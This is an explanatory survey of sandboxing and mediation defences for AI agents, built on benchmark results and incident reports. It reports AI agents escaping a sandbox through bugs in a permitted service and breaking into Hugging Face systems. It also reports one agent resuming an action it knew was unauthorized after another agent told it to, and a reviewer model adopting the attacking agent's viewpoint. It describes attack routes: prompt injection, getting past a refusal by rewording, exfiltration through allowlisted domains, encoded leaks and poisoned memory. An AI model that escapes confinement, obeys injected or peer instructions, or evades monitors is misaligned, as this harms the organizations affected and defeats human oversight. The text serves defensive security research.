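Access control also has to work at every entry point. Open Agent AI Security found that three of Hermes Agent's messaging adapters accepted direct messages from anyone by default, which made the gateway skip its usual step of refusing unknown callers. Nous Research does classify this kind of failure as a vulnerability. Its claim about the operating system concerns a hostile model. It relies on lists of authorized callers to guard against hostile people, and on the operator reading a plugin's code before installing it to guard against malicious plugins.

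The OpenClaw project objects to treating the operating system as the only boundary. Putting a whole agent in a virtual machine makes the host safer, but the agent loop, credentials, chat connections and shell still share one space inside it. An attacker who controls the shell may be able to take the credentials without leaving the virtual machine. OpenClaw can instead keep a trusted gateway separate from the place where commands run, if the operator configures it that way.

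The objection is strong against a plain container that holds every key. It is weaker against OpenShell, which Nous Research also supports, because OpenShell keeps credentials off the sandbox's file system. OpenClaw's separation is also incomplete, because its native plugins run inside the gateway process without a sandbox.

### How many agents have an isolation layer

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examined 70 agent projects, 67 of them open source, from a list fixed in March 2026.

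| Isolation for the agent's tools | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| None; tools run directly on the host | 17% |
| Separate process | 45% |
| Container | 31% |
| WebAssembly sandbox | 7% |

The largest group of projects used process separation, which appears to offer the least protection. Wei describes it as running tools in child processes with basic resource limits. A child process normally keeps its parent's access to files and the network, so it could carry out the theft in the failing-test example unless the developers restricted it further. If they did not, up to 62% of the projects had no layer that could serve as the boundary against a hijacked model.

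The share of agents that run in isolation may be lower still, because the survey recorded what developers had built, whether or not users had turned it on. For example, Wei put OpenClaw in the "enterprise" category for safety, although its sandbox is off by default.

Wei also found that every project with container isolation had a policy engine, compared with 23% of the rest. This suggests that developers who confine their agents usually add mediation too, and don't see the two as alternatives. The direction of this finding is more credible than its reported strength, because Wei also reports that 89% of projects have both features, which is impossible if only 31% use containers.

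After an incident, many projects would also struggle to find out which layer had failed. Wei found no record of security events in 40% of the projects, and only 5% kept logs designed to reveal tampering.

### When miss rates multiply

Liu and colleagues describe Claude Code's rules, hooks, classifier and sandbox as independent layers, in the sense that any one of them can block an action. It is tempting to go further and multiply their miss rates. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, the calculation runs, only 1% will get past both. In general, however,

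P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

and the last term equals the second check's ordinary miss rate only if the two fail independently.

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and each check, used alone, misses 100 of them. In the second column below, the checks fail independently. In the third, 50 attempts use wording that defeats every check of this kind, and the checks fail independently on the other 950.

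| Number of checks | Attempts that get through if failures are independent | Attempts that get through if 50 defeat every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | About 53 |
| 3 | 1 | About 50 |

Each check has the same miss rate in both columns, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference. In the third column, a third check adds almost nothing, and a fourth would be no better. An attacker who can try repeatedly will also look for wording that falls among the 50.

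Checks that read the same attacker-influenced text are likely to resemble the third column. In version 0.15.0, Nous Research moved its patterns for recognizing prompt injection into one shared file. The patterns are now easier to maintain, but text that matches none of them will get past every scan that uses the file. Hiding tool outputs from auto mode's classifier reduces this overlap, but it doesn't help when the hostile text arrives as the user's own message, as it did in the phishing exercise.

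In Anthropic's experiment, human testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. At their overall refusal rate, they would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that fooled the classifier were also harder for people, even though nobody had designed them to fool both.

Some layers are also never active at the same time. Mintlify notes that Hermes Agent skips command approval inside containers, so an operator who switches from the default setup to Docker replaces command approval with a stronger layer, the container. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates would be wrong here because command approval is no longer running.

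A sandbox adds more protection than another text-based check because it fails for different reasons, such as a kernel bug or a folder that someone left readable. If it blocks the connection to the stranger's server, it stops the 50 specially worded attempts along with the rest. But its failures persist from one attempt to the next. A folder that the operator forgot to exclude is open every time, so a 1% miss rate, averaged over many deployments, could mean complete exposure in one of every hundred. For a particular deployment, checking from inside the sandbox that the credentials are absent and the forbidden connections fail is more useful than an average miss rate.

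## How the approaches fared under the same attacks

Comparing defences such as sandboxes and approval rules requires testing each against the same attacks, and researchers ran several such tests in 2026. Barriers outside the model protected the host's files and settings well, but they did poorly at protecting one user of an agent from another. In some tests, the choice of model made more difference than the choice of design.

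### Agents as operating systems

Pirch and colleagues built their study on an analogy between an agent and an operating system:

| Part of an agent | Counterpart in an operating system |
|---|---|
| Language model | User |
| Harness | Kernel |
| Tools | System calls |
| Skills | Programs |
| The model's context | Memory |
| Files | Storage |
| Message gateway | Network |
| Scheduled jobs | Scheduler |

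The first two rows matter most to the argument. A kernel has to protect the system even when a user falls for a phishing email, and Pirch and colleagues want a harness to do the same when an attacker manipulates the model. Sandboxing and network filtering need almost no changes to work for agents.

Process isolation is harder to apply to agents. An operating system gives each process its own memory, so one program can read another's working data only through an explicit channel such as a pipe or a file. The agents in the study put every tool's output into one shared context, where it can influence the next tool call. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs, but they found no agent that did this deliberately.

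*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor to common agent defences. System prompt rules and other defences written as text for the model fail all three. Only a mechanism outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. A second model acting as judge is a doubtful case, because it runs outside the agent but still reads text that the attacker may have shaped.

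### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues sorted OpenClaw-style agents into four groups and tested the project with the most GitHub stars in each. OpenClaw represents the full-featured assistants. IronClaw puts security first and runs many of its tools in WebAssembly. Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code so that people can review it. NemoClaw runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a sandbox with a network filter.

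The attacker in this study knows the agent's source code but has no direct access to the machine. In 11 of the 16 scenarios, the attacker is a contact who messages the agent, and in the other five, the attacker supplies a malicious skill. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to a clean snapshot before every run.

The researchers used eBPF, a Linux feature for observing events inside the kernel, to watch the agent and every process it started, including those in Docker containers. They did this because an agent's own account would have been poor evidence, and later actions could have undone the damage before anyone looked. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal in any of up to three trials. For each agent, the table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied.

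| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and code run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Protection of the agent's code, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
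| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

IronClaw and Nanobot tie at seven, but the totals are not a ranking, because four attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot. The attacks that did not apply were all skill attacks. Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's low total partly to its smaller set of features. An agent without a feature is safe from attacks on that feature but can't do the work the feature was for.

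OpenClaw's total also needs a caveat, because the researchers tested OpenClaw without its optional sandbox but tested Nanobot with its sandbox on. Both sandboxes are off by default. The researchers kept default settings wherever they could, but they turned on Nanobot's sandbox because the project's documentation recommends it.

The most informative comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, because NemoClaw is OpenClaw plus a wrapper. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the researchers reached NemoClaw through Telegram and the others through Matrix. The wrapper stopped five of the 16 attacks. Four were attacks on protected resources, which tried to change the agent's code or settings or to read its secrets, and the fifth was a request to an arbitrary web address. The remaining attack on protected resources extracted NemoClaw's system prompt. Pirch and colleagues attribute this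 to a minor mistake, and they say the same of the one such attack that worked on IronClaw, which changed its configuration.

The wrapper stopped none of the five attacks on separation between users, skills and memory. All conversations and skills share one sandbox, so when the agent fetches one person's notes for another, the kernel allows it as an ordinary read of a permitted file. To prevent this, a designer would have to give each user a separate session and workspace, and each skill its own permissions.

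Two attacks worked on all four agents, none of which had any protection against either. In one, a contact obtained data that another user had given the agent. In the other, a contact got the agent to message a third person, although the designers expected the agents to reply only to people who wrote to them.

How much this matters depends on who can message the agent. Three of the five separation attacks need a second user, so they can affect a family or an office that shares one agent, but not somebody who never lets anyone else message theirs.

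The study also found a typical failure of a per-surface check. OpenClaw audits code for a dangerous function, but its check works for only one layout of the call and misses every other valid one.

### The same attacks with other models

Pirch and colleagues ran the main test with Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. They then repeated it for OpenClaw and IronClaw with three others. Counting the successes in their results gives:

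| Model | OpenClaw, of 16 | IronClaw, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

With GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 16 to five, while IronClaw's results hardly changed. The five attacks that targeted OpenClaw's code, settings and secrets all failed, even though OpenClaw itself was the same. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has negligible impact on a substantial part of the attacks. That describes IronClaw well but understates the model's effect on OpenClaw.

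Cost was the stated reason for not reworking the OpenClaw attacks for each model, and it is a reasonable one. On IronClaw, Gemini 2.5 Pro at first refused to reveal another user's secret, but a simple change to the prompt overcame the refusal. GPT-5.5 resisted longer, carrying out the steps of the attack but returning only a redacted version of the secret.

Three trials are also weaker evidence about a model than about a sandbox. If a sandbox leaves out a file, the agent will fail to read it on the third attempt for the same reason as on the first. A model's behaviour varies from run to run. Suppose an attack works on one attempt in five. The chance that it fails three times in a row is

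0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

so about half of such attacks would go down in the table as failures. An attacker who can send ten messages would succeed at least once about 89% of the time.

### SafeClawArena

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of the model on a larger scale in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. Their benchmark, SafeClawArena, has 406 tasks: 100 with malicious skills, 60 with tampered memory or settings, 146 in which credentials might leak during normal work, and 100 in which a document contains hostile instructions. They ran every task on three platforms with five models. One of the platforms, SeClaw, is a security-focused variant of OpenClaw with a Docker sandbox, skill audits, memory checks and a guard model that screens inputs.

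Each run used a fresh container with fake credentials, each containing a unique marker. For the leak tasks, an ordinary program then searched nine places for the markers, including the agent's reply, outgoing messages, memory and logs. For the hostile documents, it checked whether the agent had followed the user's request or the document's instructions. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

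| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Average | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

In a standard breakdown of the variance in these 15 rates, the model accounts for about half, the platform for a fifth, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. The model's share comes almost entirely from Claude Opus 4.6. Excluding Opus 4.6, the model accounts for about 4% of the variance and the platform for half. The other four models differ little on average, but SeClaw helps some of them more than others.

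SeClaw cut GPT-5.4's attack success rate by more than two-thirds but left Gemini 3.1 Pro's almost unchanged. On the hostile documents, attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often under SeClaw, 71% of the time instead of 58%. Niu and colleagues suggest this is because SeClaw requires a structured tool call with a field for the message body, which Gemini filled with the real password. On OpenClaw, the model writes notifications freely and can leave the password out. This explanation is plausible for leaked credentials, but it probably isn't complete, because most of the document tasks don't involve credentials.

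A model that is safer overall can still be more vulnerable on a particular attack surface. Twenty attacks on NemoClaw hid credential theft in a skill's helper script. Sixteen succeeded with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.4. The user had asked the agent to run the script, and Opus was more likely to follow that instruction.

#### Malicious plugins

The choice of model made no difference when the attack used a malicious plugin bundled with a skill. These attacks succeeded in all 20 tasks on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, with every model, and in none on SeClaw. The plugin runs as ordinary code inside the gateway's process and collects the credentials before the model receives any text, so the model has no chance to refuse.

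SeClaw avoided these attacks because it doesn't load plugins that come with skills. This is effective, but it removes a feature, so it isn't evidence that SeClaw's scanners work. Excluding the 20 tasks for both platforms reduces SeClaw's average lead over OpenClaw from 18.6 percentage points to about 14. Another six tasks targeted settings that SeClaw doesn't have.

Niu and colleagues also compared the two platforms on the attacks that each of SeClaw's defences was meant to cover. Success rates on SeClaw were 28 points lower for attacks covered by checks on a skill's permissions, 12 points lower for those covered by leak detection, and 6 points lower for those covered by the guard model. For attacks covered by memory checks, the difference was 1 point. Because the differences varied this much, a list of a product's defences is a poor guide to how many attacks it will stop.

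#### Why NemoClaw did so little here

NemoClaw's average was only 1.8 points below OpenClaw's, and Niu and colleagues conclude that coarse sandboxing helps little unless the platform also checks individual operations. This looks hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which NemoClaw stopped four of five attacks on protected resources.

This is partly because the two groups describe NemoClaw differently. Pirch and colleagues say it puts the whole agent in a container that limits file access and network connections. Niu and colleagues credit it only with running the gateway and the tools under separate user accounts.

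SafeClawArena counts a plugin attack as successful once the plugin has copied the credentials into another file on the same system, even if they could never leave it. Requests to Google's services went to a simulator inside the container. A sandbox around the whole agent mainly protects the host and limits outgoing connections, and the benchmark's scores reflect little of either benefit. The 1.8 points are therefore weak evidence against whole-agent confinement, although they do confirm that a confined agent can still mishandle whatever is inside the sandbox.

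### Rules, a model judge and a mediator

Hegelich and colleagues compared three defences more directly, by testing each on the same 252 tool calls. The calls comprised 132 attacks and 120 ordinary software development steps. The defences were a set of text patterns, a small language model (Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters) that answered "block" or "allow", and the researchers' own mediator, which checks permissions, data labels and file contents.

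| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary calls refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 58 of 132 (43.9%) | 0 of 120 | 7 microseconds |
| Small model as judge | 132 of 132 (100%) | 118 of 120 (98.3%) | 142 milliseconds |
| Mediator before revision | 124 of 132 (93.9%) | 0 of 120 | 32 microseconds |
| Mediator after revision | 132 of 132 (100%) | 0 of 120 | 32 microseconds |

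The patterns did best on suspicious network requests, catching 77%, and worst on dangerous files and archives, catching 18%. The low rate for archives is expected because the patterns check the command, not the archive's contents, where the danger is.

The judge blocked every attack, but it refused nearly everything, so it did about as well as a program that always answers "block". Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model would refuse far less, and Claude Code's classifier rarely blocked ordinary calls in Anthropic's first tests. The result is therefore a warning about small judge models, not about model review in general. Another guard model, in *CT0* (2026), fell between these extremes. On one set of AgentDojo tasks, it reduced successful attacks from 16 to four of 64, but it also reduced the ordinary tasks the agent completed from 23 to 13 of 32.

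The mediator initially missed eight attacks. Three were harmless in practice because they needed a shell, and the mediator runs programs without one. The other five exposed missing rules, such as one for a type of executable file that the mediator did not recognize. The researchers added five rules, and the mediator then blocked every attack. Because the new rules were tested only on the cases that prompted them, the initial 93.9% is the better estimate of the mediator's block rate. The misses also resemble those of any denylist, since part of this central mediator is a collection of per-surface checks that somebody has to keep extending.

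No false alarms in 120 calls is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, a session of 200 tool calls would average six mistaken refusals.

#### Attacks that take several steps

Some attacks consist of steps that look harmless individually. Hegelich and colleagues wrote 12 five-step attacks and 12 five-step development tasks, and applied three policies to them.

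| Policy | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Check each call without regard to earlier ones | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Mark a session as tainted after it reads outside or secret data | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Track trust and secrecy with separate labels | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The first policy was idealized, with permissions that exactly fitted the ordinary tasks, so using a better model to write them would not have helped. In one of the four attacks it missed, an agent saved a secret to a shared file and a second agent sent the contents to an approved address. The policy allowed each action, and the link between them was visible only in the history of actions.

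The single taint mark caught this but also blocked all ten ordinary tasks that began with outside input, such as a bug report or a contributor's patch. Separate labels caught it without blocking those tasks.

The argument for tracking history is convincing, but the perfect score is less so. The test had only 12 attacks and 12 ordinary tasks, so the true rate of stopping attacks could be as low as 74%, and the true rate of blocking ordinary work as high as 26%. The same team designed the mediator, the attacks and the ordinary tasks. The tasks include explicit steps, such as summarizing a bug report, at the points where a label has to change, and a real agent would have to take those steps at the right moments.

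The attacks were also prewritten descriptions of tool calls. No model was tricked into making the calls, and no attacker responded to a refusal. The experiment therefore tests whether the rules give the intended answers, but not how a working agent would fare under attack.

### Turning one mechanism on and off

IronClaw and OpenClaw differ in programming language, features and tools as well as in security, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to one mechanism. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* by switching individual protections on and off. They ran 2,500 trials on six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all using the same model, GLM-5.2. The 23 coding tasks contained misleading or malicious material but could still be completed safely.

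| Setting turned on | Attack success, off and then on | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1%, then 0.8% | Down 24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3%, then 0.8% | Down 34.0 points |
| Automatic approval | 29.2%, then 95.6% | Up |

Network isolation had by far the largest protective effect. Because the starting rates differ, the table doesn't show whether read-only mode would have done as well against the same attacks. Both restrictions also block legitimate work, which often needs the same capabilities as malicious operations. Command allowlists and denylists reduced attacks less. Agents completed more tasks with denylists and slightly fewer with allowlists. However, an agent could sometimes reach a forbidden operation through another permitted tool.

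*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares four setups of one agent on the same tasks: no control, a guard that checks tool calls, a sandbox, and both. The sandbox alone prevented all observed harm. With it, the agent completed six of eight ordinary runs in the first set of tasks and 12 of 24 in the second, and every failure was an upload that the sandbox had blocked. When the researchers let a mediator outside the sandbox send approved uploads, the agent could complete those tasks, but some secrets got out by the same route.

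### What a fixed set of attacks cannot show

Real attackers study a defence and try again, and in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker could adapt over many attempts. Pirch and colleagues deliberately tested the most direct route to each target and left out longer chains of attack, and Singh and Srinivasa excluded adaptive attackers. Both studies therefore probably overstate the strength of any defence that depends on a model's judgement or on the wording of a command.

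The tests may also overstate how well sandboxes work. Singh and Srinivasa also excluded attacks on the kernel, and the scenarios of Pirch and colleagues consist of requests to the agent and malicious skills, not attempts to exploit the host's kernel. The tests can show that a sandbox denied access to the right files, but they can't be used to choose between a container and a microVM, which differ mainly in how well they resist an attacker who tries to break out.

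Pirch et al. and Niu et al. also measured only attacks, so an agent that did nothing would have received a perfect score. Their results also depend on what counts as an attack, which is debatable. Pirch et al. counted an attack as successful if a contact could make the agent open an arbitrary web address. That is a serious weakness in an agent that guards private files, but a normal part of the job for a research assistant.

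Finally, these tests can undercount harm because they miss some leaks. In a follow-up experiment, Singh and Srinivasa found three leaks that their automated check had missed because the agent had encoded the secret before sending it. SafeClawArena searches for the exact text of each marker, so it would also miss an encoded credential.

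## Harm that travels through permitted paths

A sandbox can enforce all its rules and still let an attacker succeed, because the attacker can misuse the files and connections the agent needs to do its job. In the failing-test example, the developer may want the agent to read the project, open an outside contributor's patch and push the repair to GitHub, so the sandbox permits all three. If the source code is confidential, those permissions may be enough for an attacker to leak it by hiding an instruction in the patch.

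The damage that remains depends on what data the designer left inside the boundary and what the agent can do through the openings.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent without access to private data has none to leak. An outsider cannot instruct an agent that reads only trusted text, and an agent that cannot communicate externally cannot send the data to the attacker.

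The trifecta describes only data theft. An agent that can edit a project could damage its code after reading a hostile file, even without a network connection.

Users often put the combination together by accident. MCP encourages them to mix tools from different suppliers, and each tool may look reasonable by itself. A single tool can also supply all three capabilities. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues filed by strangers, read private repositories and open pull requests (proposed changes to a project).

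Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the outgoing route, but they can't control what a user combines. Willison also distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate that counts as failure in web security, and advises users to avoid the combination entirely. For the developer with the failing test, the cost of that advice depends on which capability goes:

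| Capability removed | How to remove it | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Keep credentials and customer records out of the sandbox | Little, unless the source code is itself confidential |
| Untrusted content | Let the agent open only what the team wrote | Outside patches, web documentation and most third-party packages |
| Outward communication | Block the network | Package downloads and pushes to GitHub |

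### When one task needs all three

A sandbox gives everything inside it one set of permissions. Wang and Zheng, who built the lightweight Linux sandbox Sandlock, argue that confining a single process therefore cannot break the trifecta, because a legitimate step often needs all three capabilities. For example, an assistant that answers customers' emails has to read a stranger's message, look up an account and send a reply, so a policy that blocks any of these actions would stop it from doing its job.

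Sandlock's chained stages address harm that travels through permitted paths. The stage that reads untrusted content has no network access, and the stage with network access never receives that content. CaMeL and the dual-model pattern rely on the same separation, but in Sandlock the kernel enforces it.

The developer could split the failing-test task into two stages. In the first, the agent has no network access while it reads the contributor's patch, edits the code and runs the tests, so it can't contact anyone even if it is hijacked. In the second, a fixed script pushes the finished change to one repository, and no model reads the patch.

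However, the change still gets pushed, and Sandlock doesn't check what it contains. A secret copied into the change at least stays with the team if the repository is private to them, but if the repository is public, a person or a program has to inspect the change before the push. The split helps because it leaves one small, predictable thing to inspect instead of every connection the agent might make.

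Sandlock also doesn't check that the split makes sense. Whoever writes the stages has to work out that the first never needs the network and the second never needs the private data. The customer email task can't be split cleanly, because the reply has to depend on both the message and the account. A designer can still limit the harm by letting the assistant open only the sender's account and reply only to that sender. If the sender's address is genuine, an injected instruction could then reveal little beyond the customer's own records.

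### A malicious prompt from a trusted user

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude Code leaked an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise involved all three capabilities, although the untrusted text arrived by an unusual route, as a prompt emailed to the employee. The email looked like an ordinary request for help, and all but one step of the prompt read like routine setup instructions.

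Claude Code's permissions allowed each step. The employee could read the credentials and use the internet, so Claude could too.

The 96% success rate comes from running one prompt, which a user had apparently endorsed, 25 times. It isn't directly comparable to the 0.1% that Anthropic reports for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark, which covers a range of injection attempts. The runs show that the leak was repeatable, but not how often other phishing prompts would work or how many employees would paste them.

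The investigation created a further risk. Staff shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the thread to help them detect if an agent picked up the prompt. A designer listing an agent's sources of untrusted content could easily overlook the company's own discussion of an attack.

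### An approved domain

The second case involved Claude Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine with an egress allowlist. The list included Anthropic's own API because Cowork can't function without it. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's workspace could get Claude to upload other files from that workspace to an attacker's Anthropic account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

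Anthropic had used the allowlist to filter destinations, assuming that anything sent to an approved destination would reach an approved recipient. That assumption fails for any service where strangers can also hold accounts, which includes most services that agents need. Anthropic now treats each entry as granting the agent every function it can reach through that domain.

The length of an allowlist is a poor measure of how much damage an agent could do. One entry for a large cloud provider may give the agent more capabilities than twenty entries for static documentation sites. Those capabilities can also grow without anyone editing the list. Anthropic warns that a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour after a user has approved it, and an approved service can similarly add an upload feature.

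A sandbox often has little information for distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones sent to the same permitted address. Wang and Zheng note that attacker-controlled endpoints can sit behind the same address as a legitimate API, so useful rules may need to cover a web request's host, method and path. Sandlock can apply such rules to encrypted traffic only if the program inside the sandbox trusts a certificate that the sandbox supplies. Otherwise, Sandlock can check only the endpoint.

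#### The fix

Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks certain headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because it can establish a request's origin there. At the server, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer. However, an agent that took full control of the guest system might be able to tamper with the check.

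The proxy is positioned as a mediator, since requests to the API pass through it, but it works as a per-surface check. Writing it required knowing how this API identifies accounts and which headers matter, and that knowledge doesn't carry over to other domains on the list. If an administrator allowed a file-sharing service, Cowork would need a different rule to distinguish the user's account from a stranger's.

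Even the strongest of Anthropic's three containment patterns, the virtual machine, needed a specific check on a route it left open. It was still useful because it left few routes off the user's computer, so the designers could concentrate on those instead of writing checks for every route.

#### Noticing the leak

Harm through a permitted path is also hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result causes an agent to leak data, the log records a successful, authorized API call. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

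Strong isolation can make detection harder still. Companies often install software that monitors each computer for suspicious activity, and it couldn't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs, but Anthropic concedes that the logs don't replace live monitoring.

### Limiting what an agent may do at a destination

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do once there. Sandboxing addresses the first. In CoSAI's example, a gym's agent had permissions that specified which endpoint it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying every action to the person behind it, the operation, the resource and the conditions under which it is allowed.

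Cowork's original rule was roughly "the virtual machine may contact Anthropic's API". A rule of the kind CoSAI proposes would be "this session may upload files to this user's account". With the session token, Anthropic enforces most of the second rule, but only for one service.

Credentials need similar limits. Willison's external sandboxes can include a proxy that adds the real key to outgoing requests, so the agent's code never holds it. A hijacked agent then can't leak the key, but it can still send requests through the proxy. The key's permissions determine what those requests can do. Anthropic observes that developers can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to it. Read-only access protects the database from damage, but it doesn't keep the contents confidential.

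A request can also carry the wrong data even when it goes to the right account with the right key. To catch that, a mediator needs a record of where the data came from, such as the tags CaMeL uses.

Confinement can reduce this harm by keeping data out of the agent's reach and closing routes that the task doesn't need. It does little to prevent abuse of the routes that stay open, because legitimate use and abuse both satisfy its rules. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the recipient, the data or the user's purpose, which only a mediator or a per-surface check can supply. These components are also the most likely to contain a wrong label or a missing rule.

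### Files that outlive the session

The project folder is another permitted path. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that Pillar Security found in July 2026 that trusted programs outside a sandbox may act on files an agent has written inside it. The developer who accepts the agent's repair and runs the project normally is in a similar position, but can at least read the change first.

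Stricter rules inside the sandbox can protect some of these files, but the agent must be able to write something. The programs that later read its work would have to treat it as untrusted, and the agent's designer usually doesn't control those programs.

Agents increasingly keep files from one session to the next, including memories, project instructions and the state of scheduled jobs. Anthropic warns that if any of these contains an injection, the agent loads it again each time it starts. Suppose the agent reads the contributor's patch on Monday and saves a note about it. On Tuesday the developer asks for something unrelated, and the agent reads the note as part of its memory. Restarting the sandbox would not remove the note, because it is in a folder meant to survive restarts.

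A similar problem arises between agents. A helper agent can read a hostile web page and return only the facts the main agent asked for, which keeps the raw text away from the main agent. But if the main agent trusts the helper's answer more than it would trust the page, an attacker who influences that answer gains the extra trust.

### Whether confinement holds against more capable models

Unlike the agents in the cases so far, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in 2026 got outside their boundary. They found flaws in the one network service they were permitted to use, which supplied software packages, and used them to reach the internet and break into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

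The incident extends the lesson from Cowork. Putting a service on an allowlist exposes its undiscovered bugs to the agent along with its functions, and a model that is better at finding bugs can exploit more of them. OpenAI has since added network controls intended to stop one compromised service from giving an agent internet access by itself.

OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards it applies to its products, because it was measuring what its models could do. In a later evaluation, ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. However, this reduction comes from influencing the models' behaviour, and a boundary is supposed to hold when that influence fails.

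Security specialists disagree about how much to blame the models. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an openly available model from 2025 could have managed a similar escape with the right harness, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test whose author concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface to contain a model skilled at hacking. Both views imply that an ordinary sandbox is inadequate for such a model, but neither settles whether a much better one would be enough.

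#### Green's three arguments

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes two camps in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). Many security engineers think that AI companies simply need better infrastructure and someone with the authority to enforce it. Many alignment researchers think that a sufficiently intelligent agent will find a way past any sandbox, so developers have to make sure it doesn't want to.

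Green first sides with the security engineers, arguing that the companies have contained their agents so poorly that nobody can tell from the incidents whether good containment would fail. Green sees no sign that any security team at OpenAI had clear authority over research runs, and OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on who can stop one.

Anthropic's experience supports this. After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and Willison reports that it found six in which Claude had reached real organizations' systems. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left it with access. Claude had no sandbox to defeat, so these runs are evidence of bad configuration but don't test how strong a correct one would be.

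Green argues that a stronger sandbox would not be enough, because a useful agent needs access to information and tools. The sandbox forces all traffic through a known channel, and security then depends on inspecting that traffic. Agents produce too much data for people to read, so the inspector will have to be another model, probably a cheaper and less capable one. A designer who doesn't trust the agent must therefore trust the inspecting model. Green concludes that a guarded sandbox is another version of the alignment problem.

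OpenAI offers some evidence that such a guard can work. It reports that its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors were not running on those tests. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so detecting this incident was an easier test than detecting a new one would be. But Green cites, with caution, a finding by the evaluator METR that a model reviewing transcripts of the attack often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

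The argument is strongest for agents with open-ended access, such as a research agent that may visit any website, and weaker when a fixed rule can do the inspecting. Cowork's proxy compares a token with the one it expects. That comparison is no harder when the agent is more intelligent, though a more intelligent agent may find a bug in the proxy. The gate depends less on a model's judgement when the designer can define the task more narrowly.

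Green's third argument is that a well-aligned agent may still follow orders from the wrong person. In the OpenAI incident, one agent recognized that an action was unauthorized and paused, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Agents in separate sandboxes had influenced one another through a shared service. Personal assistants have many more such connections, including email, chat and shared documents, so Green expects hostile instructions to eventually spread from one assistant to the next. Green had not seen this happen outside research.

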